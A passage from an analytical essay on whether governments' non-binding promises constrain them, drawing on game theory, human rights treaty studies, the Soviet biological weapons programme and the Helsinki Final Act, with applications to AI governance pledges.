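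Part of the earlier effect lasted. The officials who loosened the rules in 2020 and 2024 still argued on humanitarian grounds, stressing that their mines would not endanger children years later. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and Trump's reversal in 2020, the only known American use of antipersonnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. This restraint is limited evidence of a lasting effect, because American forces mostly fought wars in which they were advancing or patrolling and had little need for minefields.

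Binding law did not constrain states much better once the threat was close enough. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all left the Ottawa treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia.

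## The case that words alone do not bind

Many scholars of international politics would have expected the departures from the Ottawa treaty. They hold that governments drop or ignore promises that required no sacrifice as soon as their interests change. Other scholars think that words can bind a government, but only under some conditions, such as when citizens can organise or the government badly needs foreign approval.

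Both groups distrust rhetoric, but they would disagree about a speech that a cynical government gives in a country with independent courts and a free press. The sceptics would expect the government to ignore it afterwards, while the others would expect somebody to sue over it.

### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make or abandon without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In it, one side knows something and sends a message about it, and the other side then decides what to do. How much the listener can learn depends on how closely their interests match. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so each can believe the other's signal. A used-car dealer who calls a car reliable tells the buyer very little, because he would say the same about a bad one.

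Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing would hold back a dangerous AI system. A cautious Chinese government and a reckless one would both like Washington to relax, so both would promise to keep AI under human control. The promise should therefore leave Washington's estimate at 30 percent. Now suppose the promise included foreign inspections, which every cautious government would accept but three out of four reckless ones would refuse. If Beijing made that promise, the chance that it was cautious would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 63 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sceptics give little weight to a promise, however solemn, that a reckless government would make as readily as a cautious one.

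The model is about information, though, and a promise that reveals nothing about a government's intentions can still hurt that government later. Crawford and Sobel assume this away, which amounts to setting the hypocrisy cost in the earlier inequality at zero. Their model can't refute Schimmelfennig by itself, because it describes only cases where nobody penalises inconsistency, and only evidence can show how common those cases are.

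Another reason for doubt is that a government can release itself from a promise. Ratner (2004), in *Overcoming Temptations to Violate Human Dignity in Times of Crisis*, compared treaties that protect people from their own governments with Ulysses' order that his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, governments can usually get loose without help. Ratner adds that some join such treaties to improve their reputation, score propaganda points or please other governments, with little interest in the people the treaties protect.

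### Promising what one would have done anyway

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that governments keep most of their treaties even though they rarely punish one another for breaking them. Some concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with an analogy. A school board member attends orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut nothing. The players make few mistakes in either, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments may keep most of their treaties because those treaties require little of them.

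The selection argument is that governments choose what to promise. If they mostly promise what they would have done anyway, they will have an excellent record of keeping their word, but that record will not be evidence that their promises constrained them. Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's "depth" as the difference between what it requires and what a government would have done without it.

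A simple example with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Each country would gain if both lowered their tariffs, but would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In this example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation could not protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. Governments that can't or won't retaliate can therefore be expected to agree only to small cuts, and to keep to them easily.

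The historical record fits fairly well. In the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, Washington and Moscow froze their land-based missile launchers at about existing levels. SALT II would have let them deploy 40 percent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where commitments did become deeper, governments also strengthened enforcement. They had used sanctions only once under GATT, the old trade agreement, but when they founded the World Trade Organization they made authorisation to retaliate almost automatic.

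Downs and colleagues admit that some later arms treaties look deep despite having no provision for punishment. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of weapons. Downs and colleagues discount this case because the treaty's apparent depth is measured against the past behaviour of a Soviet political system that soon ceased to exist. But the two governments signed the treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet collapse, and it let each side inspect the other's sites. This suggests that inspection can sometimes partly substitute for the punishment that Downs and colleagues think deep treaties need.

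The selection argument is also hard to disprove, since a sceptic can always reply that a government kept its promise because the promise was easy. Political scientists have tried to test it on a pledge by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found in data on 133 countries that governments which made the pledge imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this effect disappeared once she accounted for how these governments already differed from the rest. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched governments and still found an effect. So selection probably explains some of the compliance, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

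Britain gave up cluster munitions that its generals could do without, which fits the selection argument. Promises about AI may fit it even better. Any government would want to be able to switch off its own systems, so a promise to keep AI "under human control" might require nothing new of it. Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions constrained their armed forces only if someone in either country had been seriously considering handing those decisions to AI.

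But selection works only if governments can foresee what a promise will later require. During the Cold War, Western European leaders could hardly foresee what their talk of a united continent would cost Spain and Portugal. A leader who talks about AI risk to win over a summit audience may be even less able to foresee what those words will require in five years, because that depends on a technology that is changing so fast.

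### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a harder test than arms control of whether words bind by themselves. A government that tortures prisoners does no direct harm to its neighbours, so they have little reason to retaliate, and the treaty often forbids what the government wants to do. If words alone bind, these treaties should still change what governments do; otherwise we should see decoupling, where governments formally endorse a norm and carry on as before.

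In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament across 166 countries over nearly forty years. In a simple comparison, countries that had joined a worldwide treaty usually had better records, but often only slightly. On a torture scale from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant), members of the UN Torture Convention averaged 2.70 and non-members 2.76. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47 percent of those near the top of the genocide scale.

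She then controlled for wealth, war, population, democracy and the previous year's record, among other things. With these controls, none of the worldwide treaties was associated with better practice across all countries, and most showed no clear relationship. The Genocide Convention was associated with worse records when she also controlled for lasting differences between countries, and the Torture Convention when she did not. Members of the American regional convention against torture had worse records either way.

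Fully democratic countries did better on some measures. Those that ratified an optional protocol allowing individuals to complain to the UN had stronger civil liberties than expected. Those that joined the convention on women's political rights had a lower share of men in parliament, but only by about 0.04 percentage points for each year of membership. However, full democracies that ratified the Torture Convention had worse torture ratings than expected. For most of the treaties, Hathaway can confidently report only the direction of the relationship, because her model's coefficients don't translate directly into points on a scale.

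Her explanation is that governments ratify partly to express a position. Foreign governments and activists reward them for ratifying, and may then ease the pressure for real change. The promise can therefore help a government avoid change, which is close to the opposite of rhetorical entrapment, where critics use a government's promise to press it to act.

Hathaway gives two reasons for caution. Governments with bad records may be more eager to ratify, and observers may learn more about abuses once a government has joined. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks added in 2003 that ratification is one moment in a long process. A government may begin to change before it ratifies or long afterwards, when courts and ministries take up the treaty, and her method could miss the change in either case.

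One of her results also counts against the strongest form of scepticism. The Torture Convention has an optional article that lets other governments file complaints. Countries that accepted it averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, against 2.85 for the rest, and acceptance fell steadily as torture got worse. If governments expected no consequences from any promise, those that torture would have accepted this article too. They seem to have thought the complaints procedure could hurt them, although governments have almost never used it against each other.

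### Language that wears out

Critics may also find that a norm has gradually lost its force by the time they need it. Scherzinger (2023), in *‘Acting under Chapter 7’*, uses the term "rhetorical hollowing" for cases where a government uses normative language to get what it wants but fails for this reason.

Scherzinger studied the UN Security Council, which can authorise military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. He searched all its speeches and resolutions from 1995 to 2017 for terms that might trap speakers or prove hollow, and used statistical models to relate those terms to decisions on force. The odds that the Council would authorise force were consistently higher when speakers mentioned "human rights" and lower when they mentioned "terrorism". In a conference version of the study, he put the increase for human rights at 33.7 percent and the decrease for terrorism at more than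 30 percent. That version also found a similar decrease for the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities.

The result is mixed for every side. The human rights finding looks like entrapment, and the terrorism finding suggests that some moral language makes action less likely. But diplomats choose their words to suit the crisis. They may talk about terrorism mainly when the government concerned is fighting the terrorists itself and doesn't want foreign troops, in which case the word has no effect of its own. Hollowing also means a decline over time, which is different from a lower chance of action. Schimmelfennig's theory is about governments that have to honour their own earlier statements, and counting words doesn't show whether any speaker was quoting another.

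Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, applied a similar idea to AI in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026). He argues that when governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each declaration has less influence on what people expect and do. He calls this normative inflation, by analogy with money, where each note buys less if a central bank prints more notes while the economy produces no more goods.

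Floridi's title refers to Aesop's fable of the shepherd who lies about a wolf, but he changes the moral. He thinks the dangers of AI are real and the declarations describe them truthfully, but companies and officials stop listening because they have learned that nothing happens after the warning. Governments and companies keep signing declarations and change little, because joining one more has no drawback and staying away looks bad. He also thinks the public may assume from this activity that someone is in charge, which weakens demands for binding law. Hathaway suspected much the same of human rights treaties.

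Floridi accepts that some non-binding texts lead to law, as decades of them did in European data protection. To tell a step toward law from a substitute for it, he asks whether a text has an expiry date or review clause, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He judges the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi to be substitutes. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles, because member governments review one another's performance and European legislators drew on the principles.

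This argument is plausible but has little measurement to support it. Floridi cites research on false alarms, in which people pay less attention after repeated warnings with no consequences, but he doesn't show that officials took the New Delhi declaration less seriously than Bletchley. He says evidence that successive declarations make binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. His judgement of Bletchley is also a little harsh, since the signatories did agree to meet again and obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies at the next summit. Every new declaration also gives critics another sentence to quote, even if each sentence embarrasses a government less. Floridi grants that this "discursive leverage is real" but denies that it amounts to governance, while Schimmelfennig's argument depends only on the leverage.

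### The Soviet Union and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for believers in rhetorical entrapment to explain. Governments that join it promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it in 1972, and became one of the three governments that keep the official copies. By the time the treaty took effect in 1975, Soviet leaders had begun a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

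The Biological Weapons Convention was an outright, legally binding ban, and the Soviet government had publicly championed it. But it gave members no right to inspect one another. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 a group of Soviet doctors toured the United States to defend that explanation, which some Western scientists found credible. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in 1991 his government let their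 experts visit some sites but still denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had.

Sceptics see this as evidence that a promise does not bind a government that gives up nothing by making it. The promise may even have helped the Soviet programme, because the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the treaty gave other governments a reason not to worry. Those who think words bind under certain conditions can reply that those conditions were missing. Outsiders could prove nothing for years, citizens could not organise, and the claim that tainted meat had caused the anthrax outbreak was plausible enough to serve as an excuse.

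That answer is fair, but it exposes a gap in the argument for entrapment. A government that expects to suffer for visible inconsistency can either keep its word or hide the inconsistency. Soviet leaders hid the programme, and harsher penalties for hypocrisy would have given them more reason to do so. A company's records of failed shutdown tests would be much easier to conceal than a network of laboratories.

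Exposure may not have ended the programme either. The State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

### Empty promises and the people who use them

The law professor Eric Posner has written that ratifying a human rights treaty may seem like "costless propaganda". A reviewer in Democracy Journal agreed with much of his criticism of international institutions, but thought he had missed the main way human rights come to matter in practice. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) tried to measure both sides of this disagreement in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*.

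They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each state on a five-point scale, from rare repression to systematic, nationwide terror, using annual reports by the US State Department and, secondarily, Amnesty International. The scale covers political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They counted how many of the six main UN human rights treaties each state had ratified, and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. They also controlled for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

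States that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive than expected from their other characteristics. Guatemala, for example, ratified its first such treaty in 1982, amid political killings, and had ratified all six by 1992. Abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. States with more links to international NGOs tended to be less repressive. The table gives the estimated chance that an otherwise average autocracy practised "widespread" repression, the middle point of the scale.

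| Links to international NGOs | No treaties ratified | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 36% | 41% | 46% |
| Average | 28% | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| Strong | 24% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

At an average level of NGO links, going from no treaties to six raises the chance by 14 percentage points. Going from no NGO links to strong ones lowers it by 8 or 9 points. Democracies show a similar pattern at lower levels of repression.

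Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Governments ratify because it makes them look respectable and nobody will enforce the treaty, and some then use that respectability as cover for abuses. But when almost every government has endorsed human rights, none can easily dismiss a complaint as foreign interference, so even insincere promises give activists an argument.

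The evidence for the harmful half is weaker than it looks in the table. When the two authors allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year, the treaty effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. They also couldn't tell whether ratification encouraged repression or failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent. To check whether ratification just attracted more scrutiny, they compared reports on a small random sample of countries before and after each country joined the Torture Convention, and found no systematic increase in length or detail.

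But their check couldn't detect a slower change in the reports. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as violations, which made later years look worse than they were. When he corrected for this, states that had ratified the Torture Convention had better records than those that hadn't. His correction depends on a statistical model of how the monitors changed, but it makes it safer to read the older studies as showing no reliable improvement than as showing that ratification makes things worse.

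The association between citizens' links to international NGOs and better human rights practices held after controlling for year. However, a government that lets its citizens join foreign organisations may already be less inclined to torture them. A more basic problem with using the finding to support rhetorical entrapment is that the study estimated the effects of treaties and NGO links separately. It did not test whether activists achieve more against a government that has ratified a treaty than against one that hasn't, and its theory predicts that NGOs will have influence in both cases. The result therefore supports the power of organised citizens and a widely accepted norm, but it is much weaker evidence that a government's own promise adds to their effect.

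Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) later concluded in *Justice Lost!*, based on growing evidence, that human rights laws work best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong, and may fail with the worst abusers.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that a ratified treaty can change domestic politics by putting an issue on the national agenda, giving people grounds to sue, and encouraging them to organise by persuading them that their demand is legitimate and might succeed. People will organise only if they have something to gain and some chance of getting it. Those in settled democracies often have most of the rights already, while those in settled dictatorships face too much danger and have too little chance of success. Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between the two, especially those moving toward democracy.

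She tracked the effects of several major treaties in most of the world's countries over decades, using measures that included torture, girls' schooling and child labour. The results broadly matched her expectation. Ratification was associated with improvement on torture in partly democratic and transitional countries, but not in stable autocracies. The gains were modest and varied from treaty to treaty.

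Treaties can't be assigned to countries at random, so critics can still suspect that governments ratified because they were about to reform. Simmons used statistical methods meant to separate this from the effect of ratification itself, but the methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Replying to a symposium on the book, Simmons (2010) ended "on a very humble note" and said that the participants' practical experience went far beyond her scholarly findings.

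Her argument weakens the case that Washington and Beijing can be held to their statements on AI. The United States is a long-established democracy and China a settled one-party state, and she found the strongest effects in other kinds of countries. Both governments have also made most of these statements without ratifying anything that a citizen could invoke in court.

### The spiral model

*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), edited by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, gives a more detailed account of how an empty gesture can lead to real change. It follows eleven countries, including Chile, Kenya, Indonesia and Poland, through a "spiral" of five phases. First, a government represses its people. When foreign activists expose the repression, the government denies that human rights norms apply to it. As pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners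 or signing a treaty. It then begins to accept the norms as valid in its laws and official statements, and eventually complies with them.

Rhetorical entrapment happens mostly during the phase of tactical concessions. Advocacy groups use each concession to demand more, so what Katzenstein (2021) calls "cheap gestures" in *Reverse-Rhetorical Entrapment* can have powerful effects over time.

The early version was too optimistic. Its evidence came from case studies, which can follow a sequence closely but yield no average effect, and several of the countries were small or depended on foreign aid and approval. Critics pointed out that many governments stop at concessions and stay there. In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), the three editors accepted that commitment often fails to lead to compliance and set out conditions that make the last step more likely:

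- The country is democratic, so critics can organise and win.
- The government really controls its territory and officials.
- The people who must change their behaviour answer to a central authority, as soldiers do and scattered private employers don't.
- The country is materially vulnerable, for example because it depends on aid or trade.
- The country is socially vulnerable, meaning that its leaders care about belonging to a group that values the norm.

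The model's five conditions make it more believable but harder to test. When a government fails to comply, a researcher can nearly always find a condition that was missing. Social vulnerability is especially hard to assess, because the best evidence that a government cares about its standing is often that it complied.

The same volume includes chapters on the two countries that matter most for AI. China signed the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but had not ratified it when the book appeared fifteen years later. Meanwhile, Chinese officials held regular human rights dialogues with Western governments, which let them seem cooperative. China was too powerful for most critics to threaten, and it decided for itself whose approval mattered.

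The United States ratified the Torture Convention in 1994, and American officials kept condemning torture after they began using brutal interrogation methods on terrorism suspects in the years after 2001. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote that pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to that of organ failure or death. The United States had courts, newspapers and a political opposition, and the department withdrew the opinion in 2004 after it leaked. Critics therefore had some effect, but it took years, and the methods were banned only under a new president, Barack Obama, in January 2009.

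### Where the accounts part

These accounts disagree partly over whether anyone can use a government's words against it. Schimmelfennig could assume that someone could, because Václav Havel was able to address the European Parliament and every member government was watching the others. Sceptics point to Sverdlovsk, where critics could prove nothing, and to promises that require so little that no government would ever break them. Simmons, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expect the answer to depend on how strong local organisations and courts are.

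Scholars also disagree about whether an audience will punish a government that breaks its word. Schimmelfennig argues that disapproval from other governments can be punishment enough, even when voters don't care. Hathaway's evidence suggests that audiences reward the promise and then stop watching, and Floridi thinks that constant declarations numb them. In the revised spiral model, punishment works on countries that need aid, trade or membership of a group, so great powers are the least promising targets.

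A third disagreement concerns excuses. Schimmelfennig thinks that a clear norm leaves governments few good ones. Sceptics answer that governments choose the wording and can build in an excuse from the start. In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer draws on eight disputes over international law to distinguish disagreements about which norm applies from disagreements about what it requires. Governments may have either or both. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they broadly agreed that the Security Council's rules on force applied, but not on whether those rules permitted the war. Similarly, critics could get a government that has promised to keep AI under control to accept that the norm applies, yet fail to change its policy.

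Governments can support reform of the UN Security Council indefinitely while objecting to each particular plan. At a UN summit in 2005, every member state endorsed "early reform" of the Council, but the same five countries still hold the permanent seats. *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion*, by Binder and Heupel, examines why rising powers could not shame other states into reform.

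Finally, the accounts differ over whether words outlast the leader who spoke them. Sceptics expect them to lapse when interests change, and a new leader often brings new interests. On Schimmelfennig's account, the commitment belongs to the state, so a successor would also be embarrassed to break it. Those who think words bind only under certain conditions would look at what followed the speech. A successor can simply stop repeating a promise that led to nothing else, but has more to undo if ministries wrote rules, judges cited the promise or the armed forces bought different equipment.

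## Whether the Helsinki Final Act held the Soviet Union to its words

On 1 August 1975 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) in Helsinki, together with the leaders of the United States, Canada and 32 other European states. He wanted its clauses on frontiers, and to get them he accepted clauses on human rights, which many of his colleagues did not intend to carry out. Soviet dissidents and Western governments quoted the human rights clauses back to Moscow for the next fourteen years, until communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to their fall.

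### What Moscow wanted and what it conceded

The Soviet government first proposed a European security conference in 1954. No peace treaty had settled Germany's frontiers after the Second World War, and Soviet leaders wanted other governments to accept Europe's postwar borders. They originally planned only a general declaration confirming the territorial and political situation, as Hotta (2026) found in *Towards a Pan-European Security*, but Western European diplomats gradually drew them into discussing specifics. British government historians argue in *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020) that the Final Act would have had no "Human Dimension" without Western tactics at the preparatory talks, which opened in November 1972.

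During the main negotiations, from September 1973 to July 1975, any government could block any phrase. Diplomats sorted their proposals into three "baskets". Basket I held ten principles of conduct between states and some military measures, such as giving notice of large manoeuvres. Basket II covered trade, science and the environment, and Basket III covered contacts between people, information, culture and education.

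Brezhnev got the principle he wanted, that frontiers were inviolable, although West Germany secured a sentence allowing them to change "by peaceful means and by agreement". In return he accepted Principle VII, which called for respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Under Basket III, governments agreed to look favourably on applications to join relatives abroad, make it easier to marry a foreigner, and improve conditions for foreign journalists. The wording was weak, mostly "facilitate" and "consider", but anyone could check whether a particular woman in Kyiv had received permission to join her husband in Toronto.

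The Final Act was not a treaty and carried no penalties for ignoring it. But its signatories agreed that each government would publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". They also agreed to meet again, starting in Belgrade in 1977, to exchange views on how they had carried it out. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) therefore treats the Act as both a permanent document and a continuing process of consultation.

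The text also gave Moscow an excuse, because Principle VI forbade intervention in another state's internal affairs. The signatories had declared all ten principles equally important, so a Soviet diplomat could cite Principle VI whenever a Western one cited Principle VII. LeBlanc (2002), reviewing *The Helsinki Effect*, recalls that people widely assumed at the time that non-intervention would prevail.

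### Whether Soviet leaders expected to comply

Brezhnev had been fairly open about the limits, telling the French president, Georges Pompidou, that he favoured more cultural exchange and contact, but that if anyone raised these issues "to shake our social regime, our answer will be a strong 'no'" (quoted in Badalassi and Snyder, *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, 2019). In his 1995 memoir *In Confidence*, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, were uneasy about the human rights clauses. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that frontiers mattered most and that they would remain masters in their own house.

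Anatoly Adamishin, who worked on the negotiations and later became deputy foreign minister, disagrees with historians who think the Kremlin failed to see the danger in Basket III. In *The Final Act* (2005), he thinks the conservatives saw the danger but kept quiet because Brezhnev had made the conference his own project. Some of Brezhnev's advisers wanted the Basket III clauses because they thought democratic reform was overdue and hoped foreign policy would help it along. They also told him, correctly in Adamishin's view, that the West would not sign without the clauses.

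After the celebrations, aides to the hardliners read the text carefully and were horrified. The party punished the chief negotiator, Anatoly Kovalyov, by keeping him off its Central Committee. Officials privately concluded that the humanitarian provisions "would have to be quietly buried", which seemed feasible because the provisions were only moral and political obligations.

Adamishin was writing thirty years later and sympathised with the reformers, so he may give them too much credit. But Western officials' observations at the time fit his account of the burial. NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1975), which covers the first four months, noted that the Warsaw Pact governments kept promising full implementation while making clear that they would be "firmly selective" about its degree, method and timing. Soviet commentators stressed frontiers, territorial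 integrity and non-intervention, and said that Basket III depended on the last of these. Moscow refused the physicist Andrei Sakharov a visa to collect his Nobel Peace Prize. Travel had not become noticeably easier, and Jews who wanted to emigrate saw no sign of a more relaxed attitude.

NATO's officials found one concrete improvement, a Soviet agreement to give resident journalists from six countries visas that let them leave and return. The officials also judged that the Soviet leadership "evidently feels vulnerable" to criticism over humanitarian matters. So by the end of 1975 the Soviet Union was already making small concessions to protect a document it valued for other reasons.

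Few people in the West expected much more. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, said the Soviets could write Basket III "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make, according to *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025), a review of recent research. Ronald Reagan, then preparing to run for president, complained that the Final Act put an American "stamp of approval" on Soviet rule over Eastern Europe, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalled on the Act's fiftieth anniversary.

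### From the newspapers to the Moscow Helsinki Group

Soviet officials were proud of the agreement and published it in full in the party and government newspapers. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania did the same. Polish newspapers cut some passages, and Bulgaria circulated mostly summaries. Communist commentators accused Western governments of hiding the text from their own citizens.

On 12 May 1976, just over nine months after the signing, the physicist Yuri Orlov announced a group to promote the fulfilment of the Helsinki agreements in the Soviet Union. Its early members included Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner, the historian Lyudmila Alexeyeva and the mathematician Anatoly Shcharansky. They collected complaints of persecution, checked what they could, and sent reports to the governments that had signed. The group completed 195 numbered documents before it closed.

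Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, described their method to the party leadership in a secret report that November (translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Goals of Helsinki Groups*, 2018). He wrote that the members wanted to put pressure on the government by casting doubt on "the sincerity of the USSR's efforts" to carry out the Final Act. They were relying on Western public opinion and did not seek support among the Soviet people. Orlov had asked Richard Combs, an American diplomat in Moscow, for official recognition, and wanted the United States to use the group's information at the Belgrade meeting.

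The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named this method in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). In their "boomerang pattern", citizens whose government ignores them send information to allies abroad, who lobby their own governments or international organisations to press the first government. One of the tactics they describe is "accountability politics", in which activists use a government's earlier statements to expose the gap between its words and its conduct. They give Helsinki as an example. Andropov, whose government was the target of this pressure, had worked out most of the pattern by 1976.

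Orlov's group took its name, purpose and list of addressees from the Final Act, and would probably not have existed in this form without it. Dissent was older than the Act. Andropov's report listed an "Action Group" formed in 1969, a human rights committee of 1970 to which Sakharov belonged, and a Soviet section of Amnesty International from 1973. He claimed that the KGB had largely dealt with all three. Helsinki added an agreed text, an audience of 34 other governments, and a date by which they would have to discuss it.

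Dissidents also founded similar groups in Ukraine and Lithuania in November 1976, and in Georgia and Armenia in 1977. In Czechoslovakia, more than 200 people signed Charter 77, a declaration dated 1 January 1977 that asked the government to respect rights it had already endorsed. According to openDemocracy, the dissidents behind it kept asking why the government did not keep its Helsinki commitments, and officials discredited themselves further with each lie they told in reply. However, the signatories also cited two UN human rights covenants that Czechoslovakia had ratified and printed in its collection of laws the previous autumn. Because the covenants were binding law, they may have mattered more there than the Final Act.

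The response was different in Poland and East Germany. Polish intellectuals founded a committee in 1976 to defend workers whom the government had jailed after strikes. They borrowed some of Orlov's methods, but their grievance was local. East Germany had almost no Helsinki groups until 1985, Peter and Wentker (2012) note in *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt*. Instead, applications to leave the country rose steeply after 1975, which hardly anyone had predicted. The applicants had read that the government had promised to reunite families, and they wanted to leave, not to shame it.

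### How foreign governments took up the complaints

Western officials began checking Soviet compliance before Orlov's group existed. NATO's members decided in October 1975 to prepare regular reports, and President Gerald Ford received quarterly reports from January 1976, according to the documents listed in the Wilson Center's *From Global Politics to Human Rights*. The officials were partly responding to critics who accused Ford of conceding Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union and getting nothing in return.

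Millicent Fenwick, a Republican member of Congress, met Orlov and other dissidents in Moscow in August 1975. The meetings prompted her to sponsor a bill creating the US Helsinki Commission, made up mostly of members of Congress, to monitor how the signatories kept their promises. Kissinger opposed the bill, but Ford signed it in June 1976. The commission's staff in Washington had a legal duty to read what Soviet dissidents sent them. The commission also held hearings and translated and published the Moscow group's documents.

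Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and criticised Soviet abuses much more openly than Ford had. He might have done so without the Final Act, since he had campaigned on human rights generally and Congress had already tied Soviet trade benefits to emigration in 1974. The Final Act mainly made his criticism harder to dismiss, because Brezhnev had signed the standard Carter was applying.

Soviet leaders felt pressure from the Helsinki groups. On 5 January 1977 Andropov told the Central Committee that the groups "inflict serious political damage on the Soviet State", in a memorandum reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *Stopping Helsinki Groups* (2018). This is valuable evidence that appearing hypocritical hurt the Soviet government, because Andropov was writing in secret and had no reason to flatter dissidents. But he had a reason to exaggerate the damage, since he was explaining why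 investigators had searched the homes of Orlov, Alexeyeva and six others.

The authorities removed the witnesses. They arrested Orlov and his colleague Alexander Ginzburg in February 1977 and Shcharansky in March. Alexeyeva emigrated. Courts sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile, Ginzburg to eight years and Shcharansky to thirteen. In the inequality set out earlier, Moscow faced a high *p*, the chance that someone would call it out, and tried to lower it. The arrests worked poorly because they gave foreign supporters famous prisoners to campaign for. American and European sympathisers also set up their own Helsinki committees, outside the jurisdiction of Soviet courts.

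The Soviet government also prepared an excuse. In May 1977 the Politburo sent its ambassadors about twenty pages of instructions on how to answer criticism (excerpted in the Bukovsky Archive's *Soviet ambassadors on human rights*). The ambassadors were to call the criticism interference in other states' internal affairs, warn that it would damage détente (the easing of tension between the blocs), and collect examples of abuses in the West. In public, Eastern diplomats added that socialism guaranteed collective rights, such as the right to work, which capitalist countries neglected. These arguments did not persuade the American government, but they worked better on Western Europeans who feared losing détente and often preferred to raise individual cases in private.

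By 1978 the authorities had broken up most of the first Moscow group, and on 6 September 1982 its last three members still free announced that it was closing. The historian Douglas Selvage, whose research Pap summarises, found that by then the security services had crushed organised dissent in most of the Soviet bloc, including in Poland under martial law. Seven years after the signing, a sceptic could reasonably have said that Helsinki had failed everyone who had tried to use it.

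### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

At the first review meeting, in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978, the chief American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised the cases of individual prisoners in front of the other delegations. Until then, Western diplomats had mostly raised such cases in private. The Soviet delegates replied that these were internal matters and blocked any mention of human rights in the concluding document. Adamishin judged that the meeting "made no headway". But the delegates agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980, so Soviet diplomats knew they would face the same questions there.

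Jewish emigration is a rough measure of Soviet conduct in these years, because the Soviet Union controlled it tightly and outsiders could count the arrivals. About 13,000 Jews left in 1975 and 51,000 in 1979. The number fell to roughly 1,300 in 1983 and fewer than 1,000 in 1986, then rose to about 71,000 in 1989. If the Final Act had steadily constrained Soviet policy, emigration should not have fallen by 98 percent while Western diplomats were quoting the Act most insistently. Emigration followed relations with Washington much more closely. Moscow let people leave when it hoped for trade and arms agreements, and cut emigration sharply when the invasion of Afghanistan ended those hopes.

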